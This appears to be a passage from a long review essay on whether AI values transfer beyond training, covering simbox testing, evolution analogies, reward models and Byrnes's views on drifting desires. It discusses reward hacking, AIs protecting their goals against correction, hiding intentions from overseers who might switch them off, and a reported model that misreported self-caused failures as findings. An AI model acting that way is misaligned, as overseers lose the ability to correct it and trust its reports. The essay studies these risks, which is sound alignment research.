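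Skills still have an advantage over goals under this proposal. Developers will notice if the recipe fails to produce skill in the real world, because the agent won't be able to do much, but they may not notice for a long time if it produces a competent agent that cares about the wrong thing. Cannell concedes that selfish and altruistic agents would behave alike at first, since both benefit from gaining knowledge and power.

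When only a test score leaves the simulation, and nothing the agent learned, the question is how well the score predicts what will happen outside. Suppose 300 simulated upbringings in a row produce an altruistic adult. A recipe that failed 1% of the time would produce such a run only about 5% of the time, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$, so the developers could be fairly confident that the failure rate was below 1%, but only for worlds like the ones they tested.

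Roboticists check such predictions by comparing scores in simulation with scores in reality. Developers could do the same for an agent's skills and small acts of kindness, but they could not safely do so for the result they would most like to check, the final choice between power and sacrifice.

### Physics, people and magic

Cannell claims that the exact physics of a simbox hardly matters, because intelligent agents learn to approximate whatever physics they find. This is convincing for the ability to learn. Particular skills do depend on physics, as shown by the robots that failed outside their simulators, but a rerun agent would learn those skills again. In discussion, Cannell has extended the claim to alignment, which he also considers universal across very different possible worlds.

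The extension is less convincing. Caring about others depends on how they behave, though perhaps not on how fast objects fall, and their behavior is the hardest part of the world to simulate. Physics can also affect ambition. Peter McCluskey, an investor and blogger, worries in *Blog post review* (Bayesian Investor, 2022) that an AI would be less ambitious in a world with few apparent resources than in ours. He thinks a small village would be enough to identify many types of psychopathy, but that showing how an AI treats outsiders would take something bigger. Cannell sees no reason why alignment should need more realism than intelligence does, though he agrees that the tests need enough other agents of good enough quality, and perhaps enough variety among them.

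A more basic objection is that the training worlds need not contain any real humans. A reader of McCluskey's review argues that the test is useless unless the other agents are intelligent and humanlike, and that this would require uploaded human minds. Cannell answers that if an agent learns to help many kinds of agents with different values, humans should be one more kind, and the agent can learn their particular values after release. This approach applies domain randomisation to people, so the variety would have to include whatever is distinctive about real people.

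Broad concern for others can also extend to things that don't warrant it. One critic pointed out that a simple animatronic robot gives a strong impression of agency, and that an AI devoted to empowering such robots would be doing the wrong thing. Cannell thinks people's sympathy for animals and imaginary beings is a side effect of a very general alignment mechanism, and concedes that it may be too general. McCluskey fears that an AI might fill the world with beings that look like empowered humans but lack some important inner quality.

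In Cannell's proposal, magic would stand in for technology. Spells would be hard intellectual puzzles that test an agent's inventiveness, and would include equivalents of nuclear weapons and mind uploading. Judges could then see how an agent behaves with enormous power without the agent learning anything about computers. Byrnes replies that learning about computation is one of the most dangerous changes an agent could go through, and that a world designed to hide computation can't test for it. Cannell says developers can add analogues of technological concepts if they need to.

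Some analogues would be hard to build. McCluskey wanted to know whether an AI would help people upload their minds without pressing them to do it before they were satisfied that the copy was faithful. Cannell agreed that this was a key test, but said it might be difficult in a world whose physics doesn't support computers. Another commenter asked how a simbox could represent an agent inventing better learning algorithms when the developers would already be using the best ones they knew. Cannell suggested a magic potion that upgrades agents partway through the simulation, but the upgrade could only use algorithms the developers had already discovered.

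### How much weight the tests can bear

The proposal also has to be affordable. Cannell says it would ideally add the cost of only one training run, because developers have to experiment anyway and could do all but the last run in simulation. In discussion, he estimated that this run would cost under $10 million, assuming that human-level AI needs about as much computation as a human brain performs in thirty years. A commenter replied that agents cut off from the internet would need a substitute for everything civilisation has written, and that producing it could mean simulating something close to a civilisation. Cannell thought a historical or fantasy setting with its own books would be enough, and would cost little compared with the agents themselves.

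McCluskey thought the approach was promising but expected it to fail by default, either because it would cost too much to compete or because developers would release AIs after inadequate testing. In a later comment on Cannell's post, he stood by his review and said simboxes were a valuable guide to testing AIs safely, even if the rest of the proposal turned out to be wrong. Other writers were still citing the proposal in November 2025.

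Byrnes also supports simbox testing and wants researchers to start building the software now, but he sees it as an extra layer of protection on top of other reasons to expect an agent to be safe. A theory of why their recipe should produce altruism would let developers work out how it might fail and design worlds that would expose those failures. Without one, developers who adjust the recipe until the scores look good have no reason to think that their worlds contain the situation in which it goes wrong. Cannell would like to have the theory too, but expects developers to rely mostly on trial and error, which he credits with most of the progress in deep learning.

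## The case made in 2023 and 2024 that values transfer further than skills

Both sides of the debate cite human evolution, the one case in which trial and error has produced generally intelligent agents. Soares used it in 2022 to support the pessimistic view. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, through drives such as hunger and lust. When humans later became intelligent enough to understand reproduction, they did not adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms to prevent it. On this account, humans kept their competence in a new environment but lost the "goal" for which evolution had selected them.

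In 2023 and 2024, three writers disputed the argument from human evolution. Cannell and Katja Grace argued that humans have done well by evolution's standard, while Quintin Pope argued that human evolution is too unlike AI training to be evidence about it.

### Whether humans lost evolution's goal

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Cannell measures success by the number of copies of a species' genes. If a typical great ape species scores 1, humans score more than 10,000. Cannell adds that if intelligence usually stopped species from reproducing, archaeologists might have found the ruins of cities built by earlier species that died out this way. The absence of such ruins is weaker evidence than it seems because, as Cannell acknowledges, humans wouldn't be here to look for them if their own ancestors had stopped reproducing. Many individuals do fail to reproduce,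 but he thinks evolution has backup mechanisms. For example, some people consciously want many descendants, and their genes would spread if the other drives stopped working.

A commenter objected that natural selection favours genes that increase their share of the population, whether or not the population grows. A gene that gives its carriers slightly more offspring than their neighbours spreads through the whole species, even if every extra copy slightly lowers everyone's fertility and the species then dies out. By this standard, people who knowingly have fewer children than they could are failing. Cannell replied that competition between groups restrains such genes, and that the exact measure doesn't matter as long as humans are not a failure by it.

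The objection seems right to me as a point about goals, since a large population does not show what its members are pursuing. Another commenter pointed out that cattle outweigh humans in total, but only because humans breed them for food.

Grace (2024) took a broader view of natural selection, as favouring anything that tends to go on existing, including ideas, tools and rocks at the bottoms of mountains. By this standard, modern humans could succeed without having fifty children each, by lasting a very long time and spreading to other galaxies. One reader replied that survival and expansion are useful for almost any goal, so this success would be little evidence of what humans value. Similarly, a household robot would avoid falling downstairs whether its goal was to get smiles or to help.

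Another reader noted that evolution has only ever rewarded genes made of DNA. If people's descendants replaced their DNA with some other material, nothing in that history would determine whether they had succeeded or failed. The CoinRun agent's training was ambiguous in the same way, but its designers could say that they had wanted the agent to get the coin. Evolution has no designer, so its example can show that intelligent agents may stop doing what selection used to reward, but not that they have departed from an intended goal.

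### What kind of move evolution resembles

Pope's objection bears more directly on transfer. Goal misgeneralisation requires a trained agent to enter a new environment, but a person born in a modern city was never trained on the prehistoric savannah. Their brain learned from rewards and experience in the city, so ancestral and modern humans are separate training runs of the same kind of learner.

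In the terms of Cannell's simbox proposal, evolution wrote the training recipe and each childhood runs it again. Human history is therefore quite good evidence about a recipe that developers tune in one world and rerun in another, but poor evidence about a robot that leaves its simulator with its mind intact. The evidence is mixed. The taste for sugar that once led people to ripe fruit now leads them to fizzy drinks, but concern for others seems to have survived enormous changes in technology, as Cannell argued when defending simboxes.

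Pope also disputes that human evolution gives any reason to expect a sudden leap in AI abilities. Assuming two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Other animals lose nearly all of this learning when they die, but humans pass some of it on through culture. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times faster than genes do. AI developers do not throw away most of what their systems learn, so they cannot get a similar leap by starting to preserve it.

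Pope accepts that AI could still advance quickly by doing AI research or improving its own training data, but expects most alignment techniques to keep working. Pope lists eight such techniques, including training on human feedback, and eleven recent advances in capability, and expects none of the 88 pairs to interfere catastrophically. Researchers could test this by picking pairs at random. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that Pope's two routes to rapid progress are the same mechanisms that the original essay credits for the human leap in ability. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes ended up mostly pessimistic. This part of the dispute matters less for a robot that moves from simulation to reality without a leap in ability.

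### A small judge on top of a large model

A paper on training language models with human feedback conjectured in passing that a reward model, which learns to score answers by how well they fit human preferences, usually generalises better than the policy it trains. Millidge's 2024 essay starts from this remark and gives five reasons to expect the same of values in general.

One is that reward models are small and easy to train. Developers often build one by adding a single layer to a large model that can already interpret the text. If $h(x)$ is the list of numbers that the large model uses to represent an answer $x$, the extra layer computes a score

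$$r(x) = w \cdot h(x)$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ so that the scores predict which of two answers people prefer, usually with the formula

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If the list has 4,096 numbers, the judge needs only 4,096 weights, while the model underneath may have billions. Designers could add a similar judge to the household helper's world model and train it on pairs of simulated evenings. If the judge scored an evening of washing-up two points above an evening of jokes, it would predict that people prefer the washing-up 88% of the time.

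Such a judge needs little extra training because the large model has already learned most of what it needs. It can draw only on what that model represents, which is one reason to think that values and skills might transfer together. Being easy to train doesn't show that it will keep working in unfamiliar situations.

Later tests of reward models are discouraging on that point. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that current reward models generalise poorly, especially discriminative ones, which produce a score directly, as in the formula above. Their accuracy depends heavily on which model wrote the answers, since some models write a few structured steps and others write at length. In one set of experiments the survey reviews, average performance fell by 24.9% and 11.8% on two collections of competition mathematics problems. *RM-Distiller*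 (2026) likewise reports that a standard discriminative model's performance collapsed on a test of common biases because the model relied on superficial patterns.

Other reward model designs do better. The one in *OpenReward* (2025) learned from only 27,000 examples and substantially outperformed strong rivals on unfamiliar kinds of test. This supports Millidge's claim that good judges need little training data, but part of the model's advantage came from its skill at retrieving outside evidence and reasoning about it.

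*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) found a similar pattern in critics, which predict how much reward will follow from an unfinished answer. A discriminative critic became less reliable as training changed the policy, while a generative critic, which works by producing text, kept giving useful feedback. The generative critic's advantage grew as the test problems became less familiar, and on one of the hardest sets its error was less than half that of the discriminative critic. This is only indirect evidence about values, because critics predict rewards instead of judging outcomes.

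Robots have the same problem. *GIFT* (2026) notes that a learned reward can give arbitrary or misleading scores to states that its training didn't cover, and proposes basing rewards on a person's broader intent. For *Rewarding DINO* (2026), researchers trained a reward model partly on a simulated robot picking up a cube, then used it to score camera images of a real setup. They could assess the results only qualitatively because they had no correct scores for the real setup. Measuring a reward model's accuracy requires someone to supply those scores, whereas an engineer can test a robot's skill by counting how often it drops a cup.

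### When an agent finds its judge's mistakes

A judge also faces a distribution shift as the agent learns to get higher scores from it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the result a reward-model generalisation gap, meaning that the judge predicts preferences less accurately on the optimised policy's answers than on its own training data. For example, a judge may learn that people tend to prefer longer answers, and the policy may then write far more than anyone wants.

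In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and optimised language models against the smaller ones. As optimisation continued, the scores from the smaller reward models kept rising, but those from the large model rose at first and then fell.

A judge can be very accurate and still fail in this way. Suppose the household helper's judge is right about 999 plans in 1,000, but gives the remaining one a perfect score although it is terrible. If the helper considers $n$ randomly chosen plans, the chance that at least one of them is a terrible plan with a perfect score is

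$$1 - 0.999^n$$

The helper's chance of coming across the judge's mistake is about 1% if it considers 10 plans, 63% for 1,000 and more than 99.99% for 10,000. A better planner is therefore more likely to find the mistake, so greater skill makes the helper's behaviour worse even though the judge has not changed.

Developers reduce this problem by penalising the policy for moving too far from its starting behaviour. They maximise

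$$\mathbb{E}[r(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where KL measures how different the current policy $\pi$ is from the original policy $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. This helps to keep the policy's answers within the range that the judge learned to score. It would help less when the helper moves to a real flat, because the flat is unfamiliar even if the helper behaves exactly as before.

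Millidge's essay anticipates some of this by accepting that a policy might find flaws in a reward model if it optimises directly against it without such a restraint, particularly if the policy is much more powerful than the reward model. Many of the cases that worry pessimists are of this kind.

### Caution about unfamiliar outcomes

Millidge's next reason is that an agent can handle uncertainty about values by being cautious and assuming an outcome is bad when it doesn't know whether it is good. Uncertainty about how to do something is harder to handle, because the agent has to explore and guard against errors in the right way to succeed at all.

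The helper could apply this by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from each outcome's score:

$$U_{\text{cautious}}(o) = \mu(o) - k\,\sigma(o)$$

Here $\mu$ is the expected value of outcome $o$, $\sigma$ is the helper's uncertainty about that value, and $k$ sets how cautious the helper is. Suppose a helper with $k = 2$ is in a grieving household. It gives telling a joke an expected value of 8 with an uncertainty of 3, and washing the dishes an expected value of 6 with an uncertainty of 1. The cautious scores are 2 for the joke and 4 for the dishes, so the helper washes the dishes.

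This works only if the helper is uncertain about the right things. If everyone who smiled in the simulated home was also doing well, the helper might put its uncertainty about the joke at just 0.5. The joke would then score 7 and win. The game-playing agent that could ask a supervisor for help had a similar problem, because it asked only after making mistakes.

Caution can also do harm when inaction is dangerous. If a pipe bursts in the real flat, every response may be unfamiliar to the helper, including standing still. The designers would need to choose a safe fallback, such as calling the owner, which means deciding in advance which outcomes count as safe. Still, caution is an advantage for values if the helper can recognise unfamiliar situations, because it can avoid pursuing a doubtful goal but can't avoid using its hands.

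### Checking a plan and carrying it out

Millidge also argues that judging is easier than doing. Mathematicians can check a proof much faster than they can find one, and most people can tell whether a situation is good without knowing how to bring it about. For example, the helper could do twenty chores in about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ orders. Finding a good order might be hard, but a person can quickly check whether a given order puts the washing-up before the drying.

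Supporters point out that in everyday life, judging work is often easier than doing it. Managers check work they could not do themselves, and customers choose air conditioners they could not build. Critics reply with cases where judging is at least as hard. Showing that a program is secure requires ruling out every possible attack, but an attacker needs to find only one. An AI could also hand over a million lines of code and promise that they would produce a cure for cancer and do nothing harmful, and it might be impossible to confirm this before running them.

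The two sides partly mean different kinds of judgement. A finished result is often easy to judge, but a plan is much harder because the judge has to predict its consequences. Suppose the helper cleans the kitchen by mixing bleach with an acidic limescale remover. The owner can see that the sink is spotless, but has to know some chemistry to realise that the mixture gives off poisonous chlorine gas. Judging plans requires many of the skills that Millidge says are harder to learn than values.

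Values can also be difficult to judge. One reader of Millidge's essay noted that people disagree wildly about whether a given president was good. A supporter answered that the argument concerns people's judgements by their own standards, not whether they agree. That fairly defends the claim that people usually know what they like, but a robot serving a couple with different standards still has to choose between them.

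### People's mistakes and children's preferences

According to Millidge, almost all human problems come from not knowing what one wants or being unable to achieve it. People seldom mistake a bad situation for a good one. On this view, the helper would typically fail like a son who wants to make his mother a nice dinner but burns it.

But this argument judges people by their own values. If someone's values have changed for the worse, their judgements will usually change too, so they won't see a mistake. The dispute over evolution shows how much the standard matters. A couple who decide not to have children may be right about what they want, even though they are failing by the standard of gene frequency. A smile-seeking robot would likewise make very few mistakes by its own standard.

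Millidge's last reason is that young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they are good at getting it. A brain-like helper might similarly have firm likes and dislikes on its first day, since it would have an innate reward before it had learned skills such as carrying a tray. But children first learn to judge by their own desires. A toddler can clearly want a pair of scissors while understanding little about what is good for anyone.

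A helper may also recognise a value without acting on it. Whether it acts depends largely on how the designers use its judge. If the helper uses the judge to score every plan, a correct judgement will directly affect what it does. If the designers use the judge only during training, the helper's behaviour may diverge from it, as the CoinRun actor's did from its critic.

### Long tasks in late 2026

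Millidge supported the claim that doing is harder than judging by observing that AI agents in 2024 struggled with long tasks in complicated environments. Language models understood a great deal about human values but were poor at getting things done.

That is now much less true for computer work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by a 50% time horizon, which *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) describes as the time people need for software tasks that an AI completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of these tasks doubles roughly every 3.6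 months, which would multiply it by ten in a year.

These horizons don't mean that a model can do any week-long job. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

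*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on Epoch's own work, including graphic design and research planning. The best models met 65% of the standards Epoch would apply to a human employee. They did better on clearly defined tasks than on those that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the newer models still fell short of the employee standard.

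METR found a similar weakness in judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. Reinforcement learning has produced rapid progress in mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers. It is harder to use where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm.

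AI has become very good at long tasks but still lags on some kinds of judgement, which is close to the reverse of what Millidge's argument would suggest. The comparison is imperfect, because judging a philosophical argument is much harder than seeing that a grieving family doesn't want a joke. Millidge can still argue that models learn ordinary human values easily and that designers can build on this knowledge with little effort. But the weakness of AI agents is no longer much evidence that values generalise further than skills.

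Household robots still have that weakness. The humanoid in *FetchMan* failed to fetch an object in about a quarter of its attempts, whereas a language model could probably answer correctly if asked whether fetching the object was kind. But this comparison depends on the robotics of 2026, and better hands would eliminate this difference without making the robot's values more reliable.

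## How a brain-like agent's values keep changing after the move: the debate since 2025

The 2022 argument that reality corrects beliefs but not values assumed that nothing in the real world labels outcomes as good or bad. A brain-like agent's innate reward does label them throughout its life, so its values still receive feedback after it leaves the simulation. But that feedback comes from the reward formula its programmers wrote, which may differ from what they intended.

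### How reward reshapes what the helper wants

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes describes two learning processes that would run side by side in a brain-like agent. One learns facts, as when someone hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda and gains a new belief but keeps the same desires. The other adjusts desires to fit the innate reward. Someone who tries a new activity and finds it very pleasant will want to do it again, and a depressed person may stop enjoying an old hobby and lose the desire for it.

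Byrnes thinks the process that adjusts desires resembles temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning. The agent keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of how good each situation $s$ is. When $s$ leads to a reward $r$ and a new situation $s'$, the agent calculates how much better things went than it expected, and shifts its estimate by a fraction $\alpha$ of the difference:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s), \qquad V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta$$

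Suppose the household helper has a built-in smile detector, which gives a reward of 1 when someone smiles and 0 otherwise. People in the simulated home always smiled when the helper washed up and never smiled at jokes. The helper therefore arrives in the real flat valuing washing-up at 1 and jokes at 0, as its designers wanted. But the real family smiles at 80% of its jokes and only 30% of the time when it washes up, because they are usually in another room. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and we ignore later rewards, the average values after $n$ tries of each are

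$$V_{\text{joke}} = 0.8\,(1 - 0.9^n), \qquad V_{\text{wash}} = 0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.9^n$$

After ten tries, washing-up still leads by 0.54 to 0.52. After eleven, jokes lead by 0.55 to 0.52, and the gap keeps growing. The helper's desires now predict its reward more accurately but match its designers' intentions less well. It might not need to tell the jokes itself. If it saw a visitor make the family laugh, its world model could predict the smiles and its planner could pursue them.

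The process that made this helper lose the right goal after it left the simulation can also remove a wrong one. If the simulated kitchen smelled of lemon whenever someone smiled, the helper might arrive in the real world wanting the smell, but it would lose this desire in a flat where lemon and smiles were unconnected. Byrnes compares this to a mouse that learns to associate a smell with cheese and unlearns it when the cheese stops coming. A brain-like agent might therefore recover from the kind of mistake the CoinRun agent made, but its new goal would be whatever sets off the smile detector.

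If a reward depends partly on signs of human happiness, many things could trigger it, including tickling, drugs or a large photograph of a laughing family. Byrnes argues that an AI with such a reward can score higher by forcing people to show those signs. This is specification gaming, in which an agent earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. He distinguishes it from goal misgeneralisation, which he says happens when an agent's desires fail to update, whereas in specification gaming the updates make them worse.

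### Agents that change their own world

In January 2025, Byrnes reviewed the wider debate in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*. He starts from the fact that humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with essentially the same brains and no outside teacher. They did it by generating ideas, selecting the ones that worked, and building on them. People select ideas partly through experiments, but they also use what he calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with everything else they know. For example, mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, even without a computer to check their proofs.

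This method worked in seventeenth-century physics and works in modern biotechnology because false theories and bad plans eventually fail in any orderly world. There is no comparable test for goodness, so on this view an agent's values may not keep up with its discoveries, even though its skills can.

Byrnes adds to the 2022 argument that an inventive agent causes its own distribution shifts, because it creates options that did not exist when its values formed. Engineers can try to prepare the helper for the move from the simulator to a flat by varying the simulated homes. But they can't do the same for shifts that depend on things the helper has yet to invent, such as a lifelike mask that smiles on command.

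### The designer who came back

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, so he replaces it with a fictional designer called Ev, who wants humans to behave in ways that spread their genes. She gives them brains that learn within a lifetime and innate drives such as a dislike of pain and a taste for sugar. She tests groups of humans in Africa 100,000 years ago, adjusts the design until they behave as she hoped, and then leaves them alone until 2025.

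When she returns, the taste for sugar has led people to ice cream, and the drive to explore has led them to open-world video games that they play indoors. Some people take drugs to suppress the appetite she gave them. Hardly anyone would pay their life savings to be a sperm donor, although that would spread their genes very effectively. Byrnes thinks that cultures tend over time to find things that trigger innate drives more directly, although individuals often resist, as he does in not wanting to take cocaine.

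Ev is in much the same position as a developer who tests agents in a simbox. She chose the reward, her test environment was completely realistic for its time, and the humans in it passed. But her test could not show how they would respond to ice cream, because nobody had invented it yet.

Several readers thought Byrnes judged Ev's design too harshly. People still avoid injury, even though the dangers now include cars. One reader therefore expects that an AI with a strongly trained aversion to killing people might do strange things as it became more capable, but wouldn't wipe out humanity. Societies can also correct themselves, as they did when smoking declined.

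These examples suggest that an innate drive keeps working as long as the intended behavior remains the easiest way to satisfy it. For most people, the easiest way to avoid pain is still to avoid getting hurt, but opioids show what can happen when an easier way exists. By this standard, a smile detector would be a bad basis for such a drive, since many things produce a smile more easily than improving someone's life does.

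### Three reasons for optimism

Ev also never supervised anyone, which Byrnes accepts is an important difference. He considers three reasons to think that AI developers will do better.

People may stay involved at every step and say what they want whenever the AI discovers a new option. Most people used language models this way when Byrnes wrote, but he expects that to change once AIs can judge and build on ideas by themselves. A reader suggested correcting AIs so often that they have little room to drift between corrections. Byrnes agrees that this would work if AIs always had the same abilities and ways of thinking as their supervisors, but he doubts that they will. Close supervision seems more realistic for a household helper than for an AI that runs a company, since the family can see most of what the helper does.

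Good motivations might also persist without supervision if an AI used its inventiveness only on the problem it had been given, such as designing a protein, and never looked for new ways to satisfy its own drives. Byrnes asks what would keep it to the assigned problem. Soares has argued that an AI capable of such work must reflect on its own thinking and would end up reconsidering its aims, but Byrnes is undecided about this. He also thinks that obedient AIs would not be enough to keep the world safe, since governments already fund research on dangerous viruses. An AI that talked governments out of this research would need better judgement than the people it learned to obey.

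The remaining reason is that developers may be able to give an AI an explicit goal, whereas Ev never managed to make people want to spread their genes. Byrnes leans towards pessimism here. He grants only that such plans are not certain to end in human extinction, and he knows of no historical precedent for fixing a learned concept as a mind's permanent goal. The goal would have to survive every later change in how the AI understood the world. A reader replied that concepts generalise well. Human drives depend on crude signals such as sweetness because genes can't specify much more, but educated adults also pursue goals they understand as concepts. A helper that valued its concept of welfare would have less reason to chase smiles than one that relied on a smile detector.

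Byrnes also describes an option he calls a cop-out, in which developers would choose social and moral drives they were happy with, build them into AIs, and accept whatever the AIs came to want, much as people entrust the future to the next generation. *Two paths forward*, a chapter of his series on brain-like AI, calls this the "social-instinct" path and contrasts it with a "controlled" path, in which designers decide what the AI should aim for.

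### Freezing desires or letting reward shape them

If continued learning makes an agent's desires fit a flawed reward too closely, designers could stop updating its desires but let it keep learning facts. For the helper, this would mean setting $\alpha$ to zero on delivery. It would then keep valuing washing-up at 1 and jokes at 0, however the family reacted. Byrnes thinks stopping all such updates would be too crude. Stopping them might also weaken some skills, because learned habits depend on the same process.

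His *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (2023) is more selective. Researchers would find the concept of human flourishing inside a trained AI, make it an extremely strong desire, and limit later updates so that no other desire could rival it. The plan depends on finding the right concept, and he notes that the activity they found might instead represent a person saying the words "human flourishing" in a video.

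Freezing early does not help if the agent learns the wrong desire first. Some researchers hope that the intended goal will be simpler than one that exploits every flaw in the training data, so that training finds it sooner. Byrnes doubts this, since avoiding misleading people and avoiding getting caught misleading them both require a model of what other people believe. He expects an agent to first learn to avoid getting caught, because people get visibly annoyed when they catch it.

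A frozen goal also has to apply to situations its designers never considered. For example, an AI that values flourishing might be able to talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith. Doing so would fit some of what people mean by flourishing and conflict with the rest. A person would think it over and consult their moral feelings, but an AI without those feelings might form a preference almost at random or do nothing. Byrnes thinks people underestimate this problem because, to them, "flourishing" is partly a synonym for "good", so it seems to apply to every new case. He expects AIs to make blatant mistakes in such cases but admits he has no crisp argument for this.

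One reader pointed out that Claude Opus could already reason in detail about unfamiliar moral questions. They also argued that much of morality comes from culture and deliberate reasoning, since for most of history people lived alongside slaves without objecting to slavery. Byrnes replied that current language models are basically fine because they imitate people, but that reinforcement learning will increasingly influence later systems. He also conceded that he might have been thinking wrongly about the apparent ease of extending concepts.

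Human compassion may show how to freeze desires selectively. Byrnes imagines a button that would destroy a planet of peaceful aliens in exchange for a bubble tea for his spouse, without anyone ever finding out. He wouldn't press it. But an agent whose reward depended only on visible results would learn that secret harm pays. His explanation is that the brain learns to recognise other people from faces, voices and touch, and updates this learned model only when someone is physically present:

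$$\alpha_t = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if the senses detect a person} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The model still responds to thoughts about people who are absent, so getting away with harming them doesn't teach the brain to stop caring. This would make the helper less likely to learn to cheat people behind their backs, but it could still learn to prefer jokes, because the family is in the room when it tells them.

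An agent could also protect its own desires. Byrnes, for example, has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted. Similarly, a helper that wanted to help could avoid telling jokes if it understood how telling them would change its desires. But a helper with a bad goal could also avoid any experience that might correct that goal. Byrnes expects capable AIs to protect their goals by default, but he doesn't think this is inevitable, since people often welcome the ways their desires change with age.

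### How long a simulated upbringing lasts

Programmers can design the environment where a brain-like agent grows up, but not the real world, where it will keep learning. In the January 2026 edition of his series, summarised in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes therefore advises them to "mostly forget about the childhood environment". He expects an agent that has spent a long time in the real world to have the habits and values that suit its innate reward there, much as grown children often abandon the behaviour their parents taught them. In a discussion of *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he adds that identical twins raised by different families in the same country are about as similar in personality as those raised together.

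If Byrnes is right, a brain-like agent's values would eventually owe little to the simulation, so how well they transferred would matter mainly in the agent's first months or years. The simulation would still help developers choose the reward. One reader suggested that developers teach AIs gradually, as parents teach children, instead of looking for a perfect reward. Byrnes agrees that the reward and the training environment both matter, but thinks no upbringing could make up for a bad enough reward.

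This advice is hard to reconcile with Byrnes's expectation that capable AIs will protect their goals. An agent that can protect its goals might permanently keep the desires it acquired in simulation. Byrnes treats stuck desires and reactions as exceptions, such as a fear of spiders that persists through thousands of harmless encounters. But his evidence comes from humans, who can't edit their own learning, whereas an AI might be able to. The agent's upbringing may therefore matter a great deal if it can already protect its values when it leaves the simulation, but little if it is still too naive to do so.

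The 2026 edition also warns that two common ways of correcting an agent may stop working. Researchers now train an agent, watch what it does, and switch it off and change something if they don't like the result. An agent that plans well enough will anticipate this and may hide its intentions. Researchers could inspect its internal workings instead, but its beliefs and desires keep changing, so they would have to pause it repeatedly to check them, while a less careful competitor could let its own agent run at full speed.

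### Whether continued learning makes agents ruthless

Byrnes makes a stronger claim in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence. He argues that the only practical ways for an AI to do impressive things are to imitate people, as he thinks language models mostly do, or to search for actions that achieve its goals. He thinks only the search can take an AI far beyond human knowledge, and that it makes the AI ruthless by default. For example, an AI with the goal of making people happy might drug them.

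One reader replied that developers could keep training an AI's character as it learned. People interpret new experiences in light of their existing values, which often reinforces those values, and an AI could do the same. The reader thought this approach was more than 50% likely to produce "nice AIs", but was less confident about superintelligence. Byrnes answered that learning without human input needs some objective test of which ideas to keep, or errors will build up. He argued that as the AI learns more from that test, its original good character will have less influence.

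Another reader argued that pretending to care about people is a poor long-term strategy, because people are good at spotting the pretence and punish it severely. The reader concluded that evolution favoured people who really do care, and that developers could select AIs in the same way. Byrnes replied that evolution selected the human reward function, whereas programmers normally write an AI's reward function themselves. He also thinks a superintelligent AI could work out when people were watching. Training an AI against signs of deception in its internal activity might only teach it to hide those signs.

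Humans remain a difficult case for Byrnes's claim, because they pursue outcomes well enough to build civilisations, yet most of them are not ruthless. Byrnes agrees that a safe design therefore probably exists, but says nobody knows how to build one. It might even require growing up in a human body and a human community, which would be a problem for anyone hoping to raise an AI in a simulation.

Copying human drives may not be enough either. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes discusses three ways this could fail. The AI might care about the wrong set of beings. Its honesty and helpfulness might depend on a balance of power that would not exist between a superintelligent AI and humans. Or its desires for particular outcomes might gradually override those virtues.

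Byrnes says he would definitely be confused if a company trained a model entirely by reinforcement learning, without first having it imitate human text, and the model turned out not to be ruthless. That result would count against his view, and it would be a much more direct test than the good behaviour of language models that learned largely by imitation.

### Whether AI could learn on its own by late 2026

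Byrnes wrote in January 2025 that publicly available AI models could not generate, select and accumulate ideas by themselves to any significant degree. He added that, as far as he knew, AI had not yet autonomously proved any long-standing mathematical conjecture. AI systems have since solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, so they can generate important new ideas and select the ones that work.

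Much of this success fits Byrnes's account, because computers can check many proofs, and he thinks areas such as philosophy and business lack that kind of external test. In March 2026, in a discussion of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he also cited an apparent consensus among mathematicians that language models had not produced useful new concepts. That evidence is weaker now, because some of the later proofs use constructions that were new to specialists.

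*Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* (2026) describes language models as "mostly static artifacts" once developers deploy them. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. In July, however, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) reported that the field still largely treated continual learning as a problem of managing context, the text available to a model as it works.

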